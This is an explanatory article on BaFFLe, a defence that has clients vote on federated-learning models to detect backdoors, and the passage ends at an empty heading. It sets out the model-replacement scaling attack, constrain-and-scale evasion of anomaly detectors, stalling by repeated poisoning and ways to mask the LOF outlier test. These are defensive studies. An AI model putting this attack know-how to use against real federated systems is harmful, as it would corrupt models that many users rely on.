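# Client-side validation of the global model as a backdoor detector in federated learning

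## Federated learning, backdoors and the case for testing at the clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, called clients. A central server sends the model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot check whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses.

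Client-side validation is a defence against such backdoors. After a round of training, some of the clients test the new shared model on their private data and vote on whether the server should keep or discard it. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known version, *BaFFLe* ("Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning").

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but private. In their algorithm, federated averaging, the server sends the current global model to a random subset of clients in each round. Each selected client runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own data and returns the updated model. The server averages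 the returned models and starts the next round from the average.

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds. The backdoor literature mostly uses a simpler form, which Andreina and colleagues write as

$$G' = G + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - G).$$

$G$ is the current global model (a long list of numerical weights), $L_i$ is contributor $i$'s local model, and the difference $L_i - G$ is that client's local update. Of the $N$ clients, $n$ contribute in the round. The global learning rate $\lambda$ sets how far the global model moves. At $\lambda = N/n$ the new model is exactly the average of the local models, and smaller values move the global model only part of the way there. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used 100 clients, ten contributors per round and $\lambda = 1$ in their image experiments. Each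 update therefore has a weight of 1/100, and the global model moves a tenth of the way towards the average.

### Clients with different data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution. In federated learning they usually do not, because each client's data reflect its own user, as a phone's photo library does. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case as one in which a model's error on a single client's data can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of its error on everyone's data. This complicates client-side validation, because each client tests the global model on its own data.

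Experimenters usually simulate differences between clients' data by dividing a standard dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions. A parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. With a very large α, every client has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, and as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, applied this method to CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They drew a separate class mix for each of 100 clients and gave each client 500 images in that mix. Skewed data lowered the final model's accuracy and made the training error more volatile, which matters for any defence that looks for unusual changes between models.

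The same α can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues spread α over the classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) applies the full value to each class. With ten equally common classes, an α of 5 in the first scheme therefore matches 0.5 in the second. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead divides each class among the clients, which leaves some clients with more data overall than others.

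Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Andreina and colleagues both set α to 0.9. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe each participant as receiving an "unbalanced sample from each class", which suggests that they divided the data class by class. If so, each of 100 clients gets an average of 50 CIFAR-10 training images per class, with a standard deviation of about 52. This skew is moderate, but there is still roughly a one-in-nine chance that a client gets fewer than five images of a given class.

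### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoored classifier gives an attacker-chosen label to inputs with a certain feature, the trigger, and handles other inputs normally. The attacker therefore has two numbers to watch. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it should stay high so that nobody notices anything. Backdoor accuracy measures success on the hidden task. For a classifier $f$, a set $X^*$ of backdoor inputs and a target label $y_t$, it is

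$$\mathrm{acc}^{\mathrm{bd}}(f) = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}.$$

In *SoK*, a systematization of research on distributed backdoors, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) use the name "attack success rate" and count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class. This exclusion is sensible, as one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests shows. An attack that had failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds and "bird" was the target label.

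The type of trigger strongly affects what a defender could notice. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a feature of the scene, so nobody needs to edit the photograph. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to label cars as birds when the wall behind the car had vertical stripes. In a pixel-pattern backdoor, the attacker adds a fixed pattern of pixels to a digital image, say of a dog, and the model labels it "bird".

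Label flipping makes the model misclassify an entire class, so that every handwritten 3, for instance, is classified as an 8. Andreina and colleagues include such an attack on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, alongside the striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10. Label flipping is a borderline case of a backdoor because the attacker gives up normal behaviour on a whole class, and any client with a few correctly labelled 3s has direct evidence of the attack.

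Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) exclude pixel-pattern backdoors from their earlier client-side defence, *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, arguing that an attacker cannot alter the images an honest client feeds to the model. That is reasonable when the victim supplies the input, but less so when the attacker does, for example to get a picture past a filter. Andreina and colleagues tailor their test to semantic backdoors and only conjecture that other tests could handle other kinds.

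### Model replacement

An attacker cannot plant a backdoor in a federated model just by training on mislabelled pictures, because averaging with the many other updates cancels most of the malicious one and later rounds erase the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around this with an attack they call model replacement.

Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the next global model, $G' = X$. Solving the averaging formula for the attacker's own submission $\tilde L$ gives

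$$\tilde L = G + \frac{N}{\lambda}(X - G) - \sum_{\text{others}}(L_i - G) \approx G + \frac{N}{\lambda}(X - G).$$

The attacker does not know the other contributors' updates, but these roughly cancel once the global model is close to convergence, so the attacker can ignore their sum. The attacker then multiplies the difference between the backdoored model and the current global model by $N/\lambda$, which is 100 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the server's averaging shrinks it back to the intended size. An attacker who does not know $N$ and $\lambda$ can raise the factor each round and check the backdoor accuracy of the new global model.

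A single malicious client attacking in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients continued training. The image figures are based on only three held-out photographs, rotated and cropped to make 1,000 versions. With repeated attacks, controlling 1% of the clients achieved the same result as ordinary data poisoning with 20%.

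How realistic model replacement is remains open to dispute. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as potentially very effective but less realistic in practical systems than gradual poisoning by malicious clients over several rounds. Andreina and colleagues use single-client model replacement as their benchmark, which probably favours a defence that compares successive models, because the attack makes the whole change in one round.

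### Why the server cannot simply look

In deployments designed to protect privacy, the server does not see individual updates, because they reveal too much about the data behind them. It therefore cannot look for an update enlarged a hundredfold, which should otherwise be easy to spot. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a next-word predictor with a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary. Only the weights of words that the user recently typed change, so anyone who reads the update can list those words.

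Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. In the version that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, describe, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Client $u$, with private vector $x_u$, sends

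$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R,$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that $u$ and $v$ share and $R$ is a fixed modulus. Two clients with the values 3 and 5 and a shared mask of 40 would send 43 and −35 (leaving the modulus aside). Neither number gives anything away, and their sum is still 8.

When phones drop out in the middle of a round, their masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore first exchange encrypted shares of their secrets, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove a missing client's masks. Each client also adds a second mask, at first known only to that client, which stops the server from using this recovery step to read the update of a client that was merely slow. The protocol needs less than twice the traffic of sending the updates without masks, for example 1.73 times with about a thousand clients and a million weights.

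Secure aggregation protects clients from a curious server, but it doesn't verify that a masked vector came from honest training. The 2016 analysis assumes that users follow the protocol. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect the anomalous update nor trace it to a sender.

Giving up secure aggregation would not necessarily solve the problem either. Honest updates already differ widely when the data are non-IID, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues show how an attacker can hide within that spread. Their constrain-and-scale method trains the malicious model on a combined loss, $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$. The first term rewards accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, and the second penalises whatever the server's anomaly detector measures. (This α is a weighting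 factor and has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.)

The server has the combined global model and could test it, but it usually lacks representative test data. McMahan and colleagues note that chat messages differ from Wikipedia text and that phone photos probably differ from those on Flickr. If the server had data like the clients' own, there would be much less reason to train on the clients.

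### Testing at the clients

Together, the clients hold a large and varied collection of labelled examples, most of which the attacker has never seen. Andreina and colleagues base their case for client-side testing on this. Attackers normally know the trigger while the defender does not, and they can adjust the backdoored model until it behaves perfectly on every ordinary example they have. Making it do so on other clients' private data is much harder.

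The main difficulty is that honest clients have no examples of the trigger. They cannot compute backdoor accuracy, because only the attacker knows $X^*$. Trigger images would be scarce even if nobody deliberately excluded them. CIFAR-10 contains 12 pictures of cars in front of striped walls, so a client with 500 randomly drawn images would have about a one-in-ten chance of having at least one. Andreina and colleagues assume the worst case in their experiments and give the validating clients no backdoor data.

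Validating clients must therefore detect side effects, meaning new mistakes on ordinary inputs. A backdoor shifts the model's boundary between classes, so making it classify striped-wall cars as birds may cause it to misclassify other cars too. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found little or no effect on main-task accuracy, so a client that checks only the overall score will probably miss the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues instead examine errors class by class, on the hypothesis that this reveals damage to one or two classes. They concede an exception for backdoors that the attacker has optimised to preserve performance on the validation data in use. The defence therefore depends on attackers being unable to do this for data they do not have.

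In 2019, Zhao and colleagues had clients test averaged groups of updates, and the server gave suspicious groups less weight. The same year, Möllering worked on backdoor attacks in *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning* as an intern at NEC Laboratories Europe, and she later co-authored BaFFLe with researchers there. BaFFLe has clients test the whole global model instead, which keeps it compatible with secure aggregation. Andreina and colleagues (2021) published the conference version at the International Conference on Distributed Computing Systems (ICDCS).

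BaFFLe's threat model allows malicious clients to be Byzantine, meaning that they may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by lying when they vote, and they may coordinate. However, fewer than half of the $n$ clients that the server selects in a round may be malicious. This assumption protects the vote but does not prevent model replacement, for which one malicious contributor is enough.

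The assumption also concerns the clients drawn at random in each round, not the whole population. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about one round in 1,500. With 20 malicious clients, this rises to about one round in 40. Training can run for thousands of rounds, so the assumption will fail in some of them even when a large majority of the population is honest.

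Andreina and colleagues accept that nobody can stop a client from submitting a poisoned update without inspecting individual updates, so they aim only to detect a successful injection and let the honest participants react. The defence does not identify the attacker, so the malicious client stays in the pool and the server may select it again. When the server rejects a model, it also discards that round's honest contributions.

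## One round of the feedback loop

BaFFLe adds a validation phase, the feedback loop, to each round of training. In the general algorithm, the client's test can be any procedure that takes the new model, some earlier models and the client's data and returns a verdict. Andreina and colleagues use a test that checks for unusual changes in the models' errors in each class.

### From the new model to a verdict

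Suppose round $r$ has just produced a new global model $G^r$ from the contributors' updates. The loop has three settings: the number of validating clients $n$, the look-back parameter $\ell$ and the quorum threshold $q$. Andreina and colleagues mostly use $n = 10$, $\ell = 20$ and $q = 5$. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The server puts together the history, which consists of the last $\ell + 1$ global models that it accepted.
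2. It draws $n$ validating clients uniformly at random from all the clients and sends each of them $G^r$ and the history.
3. Each validating client runs the test on its own data and returns one bit, 0 for "clean" or 1 for "poisoned".
4. The server counts the "poisoned" votes. It rejects $G^r$ if there are at least $q$ of them and otherwise accepts it.

With the usual settings, the new model is removed if at least five of the ten votes are "poisoned". The clients compare the latest change between successive models with the 20 changes before it, so they need a history of 21 models.

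An accepted model joins the history, and the next round starts from it. After a rejection, the server discards $G^r$ and starts the next round from $G^{r-1}$ with newly drawn contributors. The server can roll back only one step, so a backdoor that gets past the vote is hard to remove later. The backdoored model enters the history as a trusted reference, and the next model will probably contain much the same backdoor, so the validating clients see no sudden change between the two. Honest training may gradually remove the backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed, but the loop has no step for revisiting an earlier decision.

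### Clients that do not answer

In the basic algorithm the server waits for all $n$ verdicts, so a single missing verdict can hold up the round. Phones often lose their connection, and a malicious client could stay silent on purpose. Andreina and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the server could accept the model unless $q$ clients vote to reject it. A silent client then has the same effect as one that votes "clean".

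This keeps training going, but the defence gets weaker as more clients drop out. If three of the ten drop out, the five "poisoned" votes needed for a rejection have to come from the remaining seven. If six drop out, the server cannot reject anything. It could lower $q$ to match the turnout, but then fewer malicious voters could force a rejection.

### Voting and training in one visit

A separate validation phase adds an exchange of messages to every round, during which no client trains. Andreina and colleagues avoid this by having the same clients validate and train. The contributors selected for round $r$ first test $G^{r-1}$, the model from the previous round. A client that finds nothing wrong trains on it straight away and sends its vote with its local update, while one that finds the model suspicious votes against it and does not train.

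The saving depends on the model usually being clean, because clients train before they know the result of the vote. If the vote goes against $G^{r-1}$, every client that passed it has trained on a model that the server is about to discard. Their updates are changes to the rejected model, so they are of little use for the older one. At $q = 5$, at most five of the ten clients waste their work. The larger loss is time. The attacker spoils one round and the next produces no usable model either, so a rejection wastes two rounds instead of one, although each round is shorter.

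The shortcut also has a small drawback when the model is accepted. If three clients vote "poisoned" and seven disagree, the model goes ahead, but those three contribute no training that round. Clients with unusual data would probably sit out more often than the rest, and the model may need their data most.

### What a round costs

Most of the extra traffic comes from the history. Andreina and colleagues put the size of their model at about 10 MB, so with $\ell = 20$ each selected client downloads about 200 MB. They estimate that existing compression techniques would cut this tenfold, to about 20 MB, but their implementation sends the full history.

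In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round, so each client participates about twice in 20 rounds and downloads about 40 MB of compressed models in that time. Andreina and colleagues call this figure conservative, because a client selected again within 20 rounds needs only the models it has missed. This saves much less in the FEMNIST experiments, which have 3,550 clients. There the server selects a given client about once in 355 rounds, so nearly every selected client needs the whole history.

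In ordinary federated averaging, a contributor downloads only one model. Sending the history increases the server's uncompressed traffic to ten clients from 100 MB to about 2 GB per round. Compression would shrink both numbers, so the history would still multiply the download by about 20. The download also grows with the size of the model. At 1 GB per model, a selected client would have to fetch about 20 GB.

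Testing also takes computation. A client that receives the full history runs 22 models over its data, which means 11,000 predictions for 500 images. Training on the same images for two passes processes 1,000 examples, each of which takes roughly as much computation as three predictions. By this rough count, testing takes more than three times as much computation as training, unless the client has kept its results from an earlier round.

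### Why the defence starts late

The loop cannot run from the first round because it needs accepted models to compare with. Collecting enough of them takes only about 20 rounds at the usual setting. The more serious obstacle is that early in training, the model changes sharply from round to round, so an honest update can shift the error rates of individual classes as much as an attack would. Andreina and colleagues warn that validating clients would then reject clean models and slow training.

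The experiments tested the defence from two starting points. The first set began with a model that had trained for 10,000 clean rounds and had an accuracy above 90%. It trained for another 20 rounds to fill the history, then the defence was switched on and poisoned updates were injected in rounds 30, 35 and 40. The second set trained a model from scratch and switched the defence on after 500 rounds or slightly later (the paper gives both 500 and 530), when the model was starting to settle.

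Starting the defence late leaves the early rounds unprotected. Andreina and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because a model that is still changing fast also loses a backdoor fast. They tested this by letting the attacker poison rounds 100 and 300 of the second set, before the defence was running. Backdoor accuracy fell sharply within a single round on CIFAR-10, and less sharply on FEMNIST, where the model converged more slowly. Once the defence was on, the attacker injected a backdoor about every 15 rounds, and the defence missed only one injection, on FEMNIST.

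This is decent evidence that old attacks do not undermine the defence, but the experiments do not cover an attack just before it starts. The injection in round 300 came about 200 rounds before the defence began, so none of the models in the first history were freshly poisoned. An attacker who struck ten rounds before the start could place a backdoored model among the trusted references. Whoever runs the system also has to decide when the model is stable enough to start the defence, and starting later gives the attacker more unprotected rounds.

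In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) count the need for benign early rounds among BaFFLe's main weaknesses. In their tests, they gave BaFFLe 30 attack-free warm-up rounds, starting at round 100 of training. Their own defence needs no history because it compares updates within a single round. It separated poisoned from benign updates without error from round 1 onwards, but in round 0 it flagged every benign update too. A completely untrained model therefore seems to be a poor basis for comparison, even for a defence that needs no history.

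### Stalling by repeated poisoning

A rejection leaves the attacker in the pool and discards the honest updates. Rieger and colleagues count this lost work as another weakness. Defences that evaluate updates separately avoid the loss. In *FIDELIS* (2025), for example, clients vote on each update, and the server drops only those that do not win a majority.

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) argue in *FLShield* that if an attacker infects the averaged model in every round, that model fails validation in every round and the defence halts training. They use this argument in their introduction to explain why they test blends of several updates instead of the global model. They did not measure the effect, and their experiments did not include BaFFLe.

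The size of the problem is easy to estimate. If a share $m$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten contributors at random, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is

$$p = 1 - (1-m)^{10}.$$

Suppose every malicious client attacks whenever the server selects it, and the vote is always right. With separate validating clients, a fraction $1-p$ of rounds yields an accepted model. With the shortcut, each poisoned round also spoils the next, so the fraction falls to $(1-p)/(1+p)$.

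| Malicious clients | Rounds with at least one malicious contributor | Rounds per accepted model, separate validators | Rounds per accepted model, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 65% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 89% | 9.3 | 17.6 |

Training never stops completely in this calculation, because some rounds have no malicious contributor, but at 20% it is too slow for many purposes. BaFFLe's assumption of an honest majority protects the vote but doesn't prevent this slowdown. With ten malicious clients among 100, honest clients almost always form a majority of the ten selected, yet about two rounds in three include at least one malicious client.

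Stalling is also easier than planting a backdoor because the attacker does not have to hide anything. A crude update that ruins the model is enough to trigger a rejection.

Still, without the defence the same crude update would have entered the global model. Slow training is usually better than a corrupted model, so the objection counts more against relying on rejection alone than against validation. How well BaFFLe copes with frequent attacks is an open question. In the heaviest attack that Andreina and colleagues report, one round in five is poisoned, for only three injections. That frequency would be expected if about 2% of the clients were malicious.

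### Possible replies

The simplest remedy would be to select fewer contributors per round, since a smaller group is more likely to be clean. With 10% of clients malicious, cutting the group from ten to five reduces the share of poisoned rounds from 65% to 41%, but it also halves the number of honest updates in each accepted model. If a fraction $m$ of clients is malicious, a round with $c$ contributors adds on average $c(1-m)^c$ honest updates to an accepted model. Here that average falls from 3.5 to 3.0. With 20% malicious it rises from 1.1 to 1.6, so the smaller group helps only when there are many attackers. Smaller groups also give each client less privacy under secure aggregation, because the server receives a sum of fewer updates. Andreina and colleagues used ten contributors throughout, so this remedy is untested for BaFFLe.

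BaFFLe already selects new contributors after a rejection, and the table accounts for this. Rieger and colleagues describe a more extensive version, in which the server repeats the training with subsets of the clients until no one notices a backdoor. They mention that an attacker should expect this, but they do not test it.

The server could also identify attackers by recording who contributed to rejected rounds, though BaFFLe keeps no such record. The server chooses the contributors, so it knows who took part even when secure aggregation hides what they sent. Suppose one client in 100 is malicious and attacks every time. The first rejection leaves that round's ten contributors as suspects. After the second, fewer than one honest client on average will have been present both times, so two or three rejections would nearly identify the attacker. The record would be much less useful against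 many attackers. With 20 malicious clients among 100, about 88% of the rounds in which an honest client takes part would be rejected, so taking part in a rejected round would be weak evidence of malice. Attackers could make the record even less useful by behaving well in some rounds.

*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) describes a search within a single round. When the global model's convergence suggests an attack, the server splits the contributors into halves, averages the updates in each half, and asks a random group of clients to report the loss (a measure of prediction error) of each average. It repeats the halving to locate the suspected attackers, then excludes their updates, along with some honest ones for a few rounds. The method worked in experiments against untargeted poisoning, where the attacker tries to make the whole model worse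 and the loss rises visibly. A backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions almost unchanged would raise the reported losses far less, giving the search weaker evidence. The search also conflicts with secure aggregation, because each average covers fewer clients until the server sees a single client's update.

Falling back on filtering has the most experimental support. In *Siren*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021) have each client set aside a small part of its data, test the global model's accuracy on it, and raise an alarm if necessary. The server uses these alarms, together with the individual updates and their accuracies, to decide which updates to combine, rather than discarding the round because of the alarms. The researchers report that this worked better than existing defences in tests with up to 200 clients on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With 40% of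 clients malicious, for example, they give an accuracy of 90.94%, against 91.46% for their baseline. They also report that the system can recover after a successful attack. *CoSIFL* (2025) follows the same pattern, with a one-bit alarm from each client and two-phase detection at the server.

An accuracy of 90.94% shows that training can continue under heavy attack, which is the main point at issue in the stalling objection, but the model could still contain backdoors, since these need not reduce accuracy. The filtering in *Siren* also requires the server to see individual updates and to have a small test set, preferably one that resembles the clients' combined data. BaFFLe was designed to avoid both requirements. In *Siren+*, a later paper on combining such alarms with privacy protection, Guo, Wang and colleagues describe a fundamental conflict between defending against malicious updates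 and defending against attempts to infer private data.

A compromise would be to keep secure aggregation in ordinary rounds and reveal the updates only after a rejection. But any client able to get a model rejected could then expose honest contributors' updates from that round to the server, and a curious server would benefit from rejections.

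## How a client judges a new model

The test that Andreina and colleagues give each validating client, their Algorithm 2, needs no examples of the trigger. With a look-back parameter of $\ell = 20$, it works like this:

1. The client runs the 21 models in the history and the new model on the same labelled examples.
2. It computes two error rates per class for each model.
3. It subtracts each model's error rates from those of the model before it, which gives 20 past changes and one new change.
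4. It computes the local outlier factor (LOF) of the new change, a score for how isolated that change is among the past ones.
5. It votes "poisoned" if this score is above the average score of the last five trusted changes, and "clean" otherwise.

The example pictures have to stay the same for all 22 models. Otherwise a difference in error rates could come from the pictures rather than the models.

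### Two kinds of error per class

The source-focused error of a class is the share of its examples that the model gets wrong. For a model $f$, a dataset $D$ and the subset $D_y$ of examples whose true class is $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y\to *} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D_y : f(x)\neq y\}|}{|D_y|}.$$

The target-focused error, $\mathrm{err}_D(f)^{*\to y}$, covers the opposite mistake, where the model puts an example from another class into class $y$. Andreina and colleagues describe the two errors as the complements of recall and precision. On that reading, the target-focused error is the share of the examples the model assigns to $y$ that belong to another class.

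Suppose a client has 500 pictures, 50 from each of ten classes. If the model gets five of the 50 cars wrong, the source-focused error for cars is 10%. If it labels 60 pictures "bird" and 15 of them show something else, the target-focused error for birds is 25%. If a backdoor then causes the next model to label six more cars as birds, the error for cars rises to 22% (11 of 50) and the error for birds to about 32% (21 of 66).

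The change from a model $f$ to its successor $f'$ has one entry of each kind per class:

$$v^s_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y\to *} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{y\to *}, \qquad v^t_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{*\to y} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{*\to y}.$$

With ten classes, this gives a vector of 20 numbers. The client subtracts the new error from the old one, so extra mistakes appear as negative numbers.

The two kinds of error partly overlap, but they reveal different attacks. If a backdoor makes the model label six pictures from six different classes as "bird", each of those classes has only one more mistake, which could easily be chance. The target-focused error for birds includes all six mistakes.

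### Why the classes stay separate

In the car example, the six misclassified pictures out of 500 lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Honest training in the same round could easily correct six mistakes on other classes and cancel that drop, but the error for cars would still rise by 12 points.

Andreina and colleagues tested this idea by training a model on CIFAR-10, making a poisoned counterpart of each clean version, and comparing the error rates per class. They plot class 7 as an example, which is horses in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering. If they used their standard attack, which makes the model label cars as birds, the backdoor can also affect an unrelated class. That is a good reason to monitor every class, though one plotted class doesn't show how often this happens.

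Möllering had already looked at errors class by class in her thesis and found that a fresh backdoor typically raised the error rate of one class. But her test combined the changes in all classes into a single score, and rejected the model if that score was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its recent mean.

BaFFLe keeps the change in the number of mistakes for each class as a vector. Combining these changes into a single number would lose information. If a client added them up, six more mistakes on cars and six fewer on cats would cancel out. Adding their absolute values prevents the cancelling but still ignores which classes changed. Suppose the model regularly makes three more mistakes on cats and three fewer on dogs, or the reverse. The absolute changes then add up to six in an ordinary round, and six new mistakes on cars would give the same total. With the whole vector,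 a change of ordinary size can still stand out if it affects an unusual class.

### The local outlier factor

The client now has 20 past changes, which are points in a 20-dimensional space, and must check whether the new point fits in with them. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced a score for this purpose in *LOF* in 2000. They reasoned that a fixed distance is a poor criterion for an outlier when some clusters are much denser than others, because a gap that is normal in a loose cluster can be very unusual next to a tight one. LOF therefore compares how far a point is from its neighbours with how far those neighbours are from their own.

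The calculation has four steps, for a chosen number of neighbours $k$:

- The **k-distance** of a point is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The neighbourhood $N_k(p)$ contains every other point within the k-distance of $p$, so it can have more than $k$ members if there are ties.
- The **reachability distance** from $p$ to a neighbour $o$ is the actual distance $d(p,o)$ or the k-distance of $o$, whichever is larger: $\text{reach-dist}_k(p,o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\, d(p,o)\}$. This evens out random differences between points that are very close together.
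- The **local reachability density** is the inverse of the average reachability distance:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)} \text{reach-dist}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}.$$

- The **local outlier factor** is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point itself:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)}.$$

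A point deep inside a cluster has about the same density as its neighbours, so its LOF is close to 1. Breunig and colleagues also prove bounds for larger values. For example, a point's LOF is between 4 and 6 if its reachability distances to its neighbours are four to six times as large as those neighbours' reachability distances to their own neighbours.

Each client compares the change in its error rates under the new model with its own past changes. A client whose error rates vary widely from round to round therefore tolerates a larger change than one whose error rates are steady. This suits client-side validation because the server doesn't have to set a common limit for clients with very different data.

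BaFFLe uses $k = \lceil \ell/2 \rceil$ neighbours and sets its threshold to the mean LOF of the last $\lfloor \ell/4 \rfloor$ trusted updates. At $\ell = 20$, it uses ten neighbours and averages five scores.

### A small example

A client might track only two numbers, the extra mistakes on cars and the extra mistakes on ships. (Counting extra mistakes as positive doesn't affect the distances.) Its four past changes are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). For $\ell = 4$, BaFFLe's rules give $k = 2$ and a threshold based on one score.

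The four points are the corners of a square. Each corner is at a distance of 1 from its two nearest neighbours, so its k-distance, reachability distances and density are all 1. Every past change therefore has a LOF of 1, and the threshold is also 1.

A new change of (6,0) has (1,0) and (1,1) as its nearest neighbours, at distances of 5 and about 5.10. The average distance is 5.05, which is also the LOF because both neighbours have a density of 1. The table gives the results for some other changes, with the neighbours' densities calculated from the four past changes alone.

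| New change (cars, ships) | Average reachability distance | LOF | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | clean |
| (2,0) | 1.21 | 1.21 | poisoned |
| (6,0) | 5.05 | 5.05 | poisoned |
| (−6,0) | 6.04 | 6.04 | poisoned |

The client has good reason to vote against six extra mistakes on cars. But it also votes against (2,0), which is only one mistake more than it has seen before and could easily come from honest training. If changes are whole numbers, only exact repeats of the four past changes pass.

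Real scores would be less tidy than in this example, scattered around 1 with a mean that is probably slightly higher. The threshold would still be strict because ordinary scores fall on both sides of their mean. If clean models' scores were spread symmetrically and did not drift over time, a client would vote against about half of all clean models. Outlier scores tend to have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median and makes false votes less common than that. When the server ran the test alone on CIFAR-10 with $\ell$ at 10 or 20, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. BaFFLe relies on the quorum to keep the remaining false votes from rejecting clean models.

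A strict threshold may well be right for clients with little data. Möllering let clients vote with a version of her test that adds up the changes in target-focused error, and three votes were enough to reject a model. With a tolerance of two standard deviations, the vote flagged about 80% of poisoned updates and 8% of clean ones. With three standard deviations, it flagged only 5.5% of poisoned updates and 0.5% of clean ones. She did only three runs at the wider setting, compared with 12 at the narrower one, but the gap is so large that I don't expect more runs to close it.

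In the last row of the table, six fewer mistakes on cars produce a higher score than six more, because LOF measures distance in any direction. Andreina and colleagues justify their test on the grounds that a backdoor should raise error rates, but the test also flags sudden improvements. This fits their warning against starting the defence too early, when honest updates still improve the model in large steps.

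### How much history to use

The look-back parameter $\ell$ determines how many past changes the client has. Under BaFFLe's rules, it also determines how many neighbours and threshold scores the client uses. Andreina and colleagues want $\ell$ to be large enough to give a stable reference but small enough to exclude outdated models from the decision.

At $\ell = 10$, the client compares the new change with five neighbours, and its threshold is the mean of only two scores. Breunig and colleagues recommend at least ten neighbours. They found that with fewer, some points in uniformly distributed data can score well above 1 even though there are no outliers. BaFFLe reaches ten neighbours at $\ell = 20$, but the recommendation only weakly supports this setting because it comes from datasets with hundreds of points and BaFFLe has 20. The defence did miss every attack on FEMNIST at $\ell = 10$.

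A long history has a different problem, because it can include changes from when the model was less stable. Suppose the client in the example also has two old changes in its history, (7,0) and (6,1). The suspicious change (6,0) now has two close neighbours, which are isolated from the other changes. If $k$ stays at 2, the LOF of the suspicious change falls from 5.05 to exactly 1, and the client votes "clean". BaFFLe's rule would raise $k$ to 3 for six past changes, which gives a LOF of about 1.9, still above the threshold but much lower than 5.05.

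Andreina and colleagues mention a different risk in a footnote: large old changes may cause clients to reject a genuine model. With LOF, such changes seem more likely to mask an attack. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments also suggest this, as longer histories generally led to fewer rejections. On FEMNIST, however, the defence rejected nothing at $\ell = 10$ and caught the attacks at $\ell = 20$.

Möllering's results show a similar pattern for a different test, which compared the error rates of the classes within each round. In her example, the test detected 99% of poisoned rounds with a window of 10 rounds, 87% with a window of 100, and 5% with a window of 1,000. The false alarm rates for these windows were 3.9%, 0.5% and zero. Her runs lasted about 3,000 rounds and began with an untrained model, so the longest window probably contained enough early variation to make almost anything look normal.

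The threshold can also rise, largely regardless of $\ell$, because a change counts as trusted once the server accepts the model, even if this client voted against it. Suppose a client gives a new model a score of 5 and the other clients outvote it. If the other four scores in its threshold are 1 and the scores stay the same, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.8 until that change is no longer among the last five. Accepting a backdoored model can therefore make the clients that voted against it more tolerant for several rounds.

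### What the paper leaves unclear

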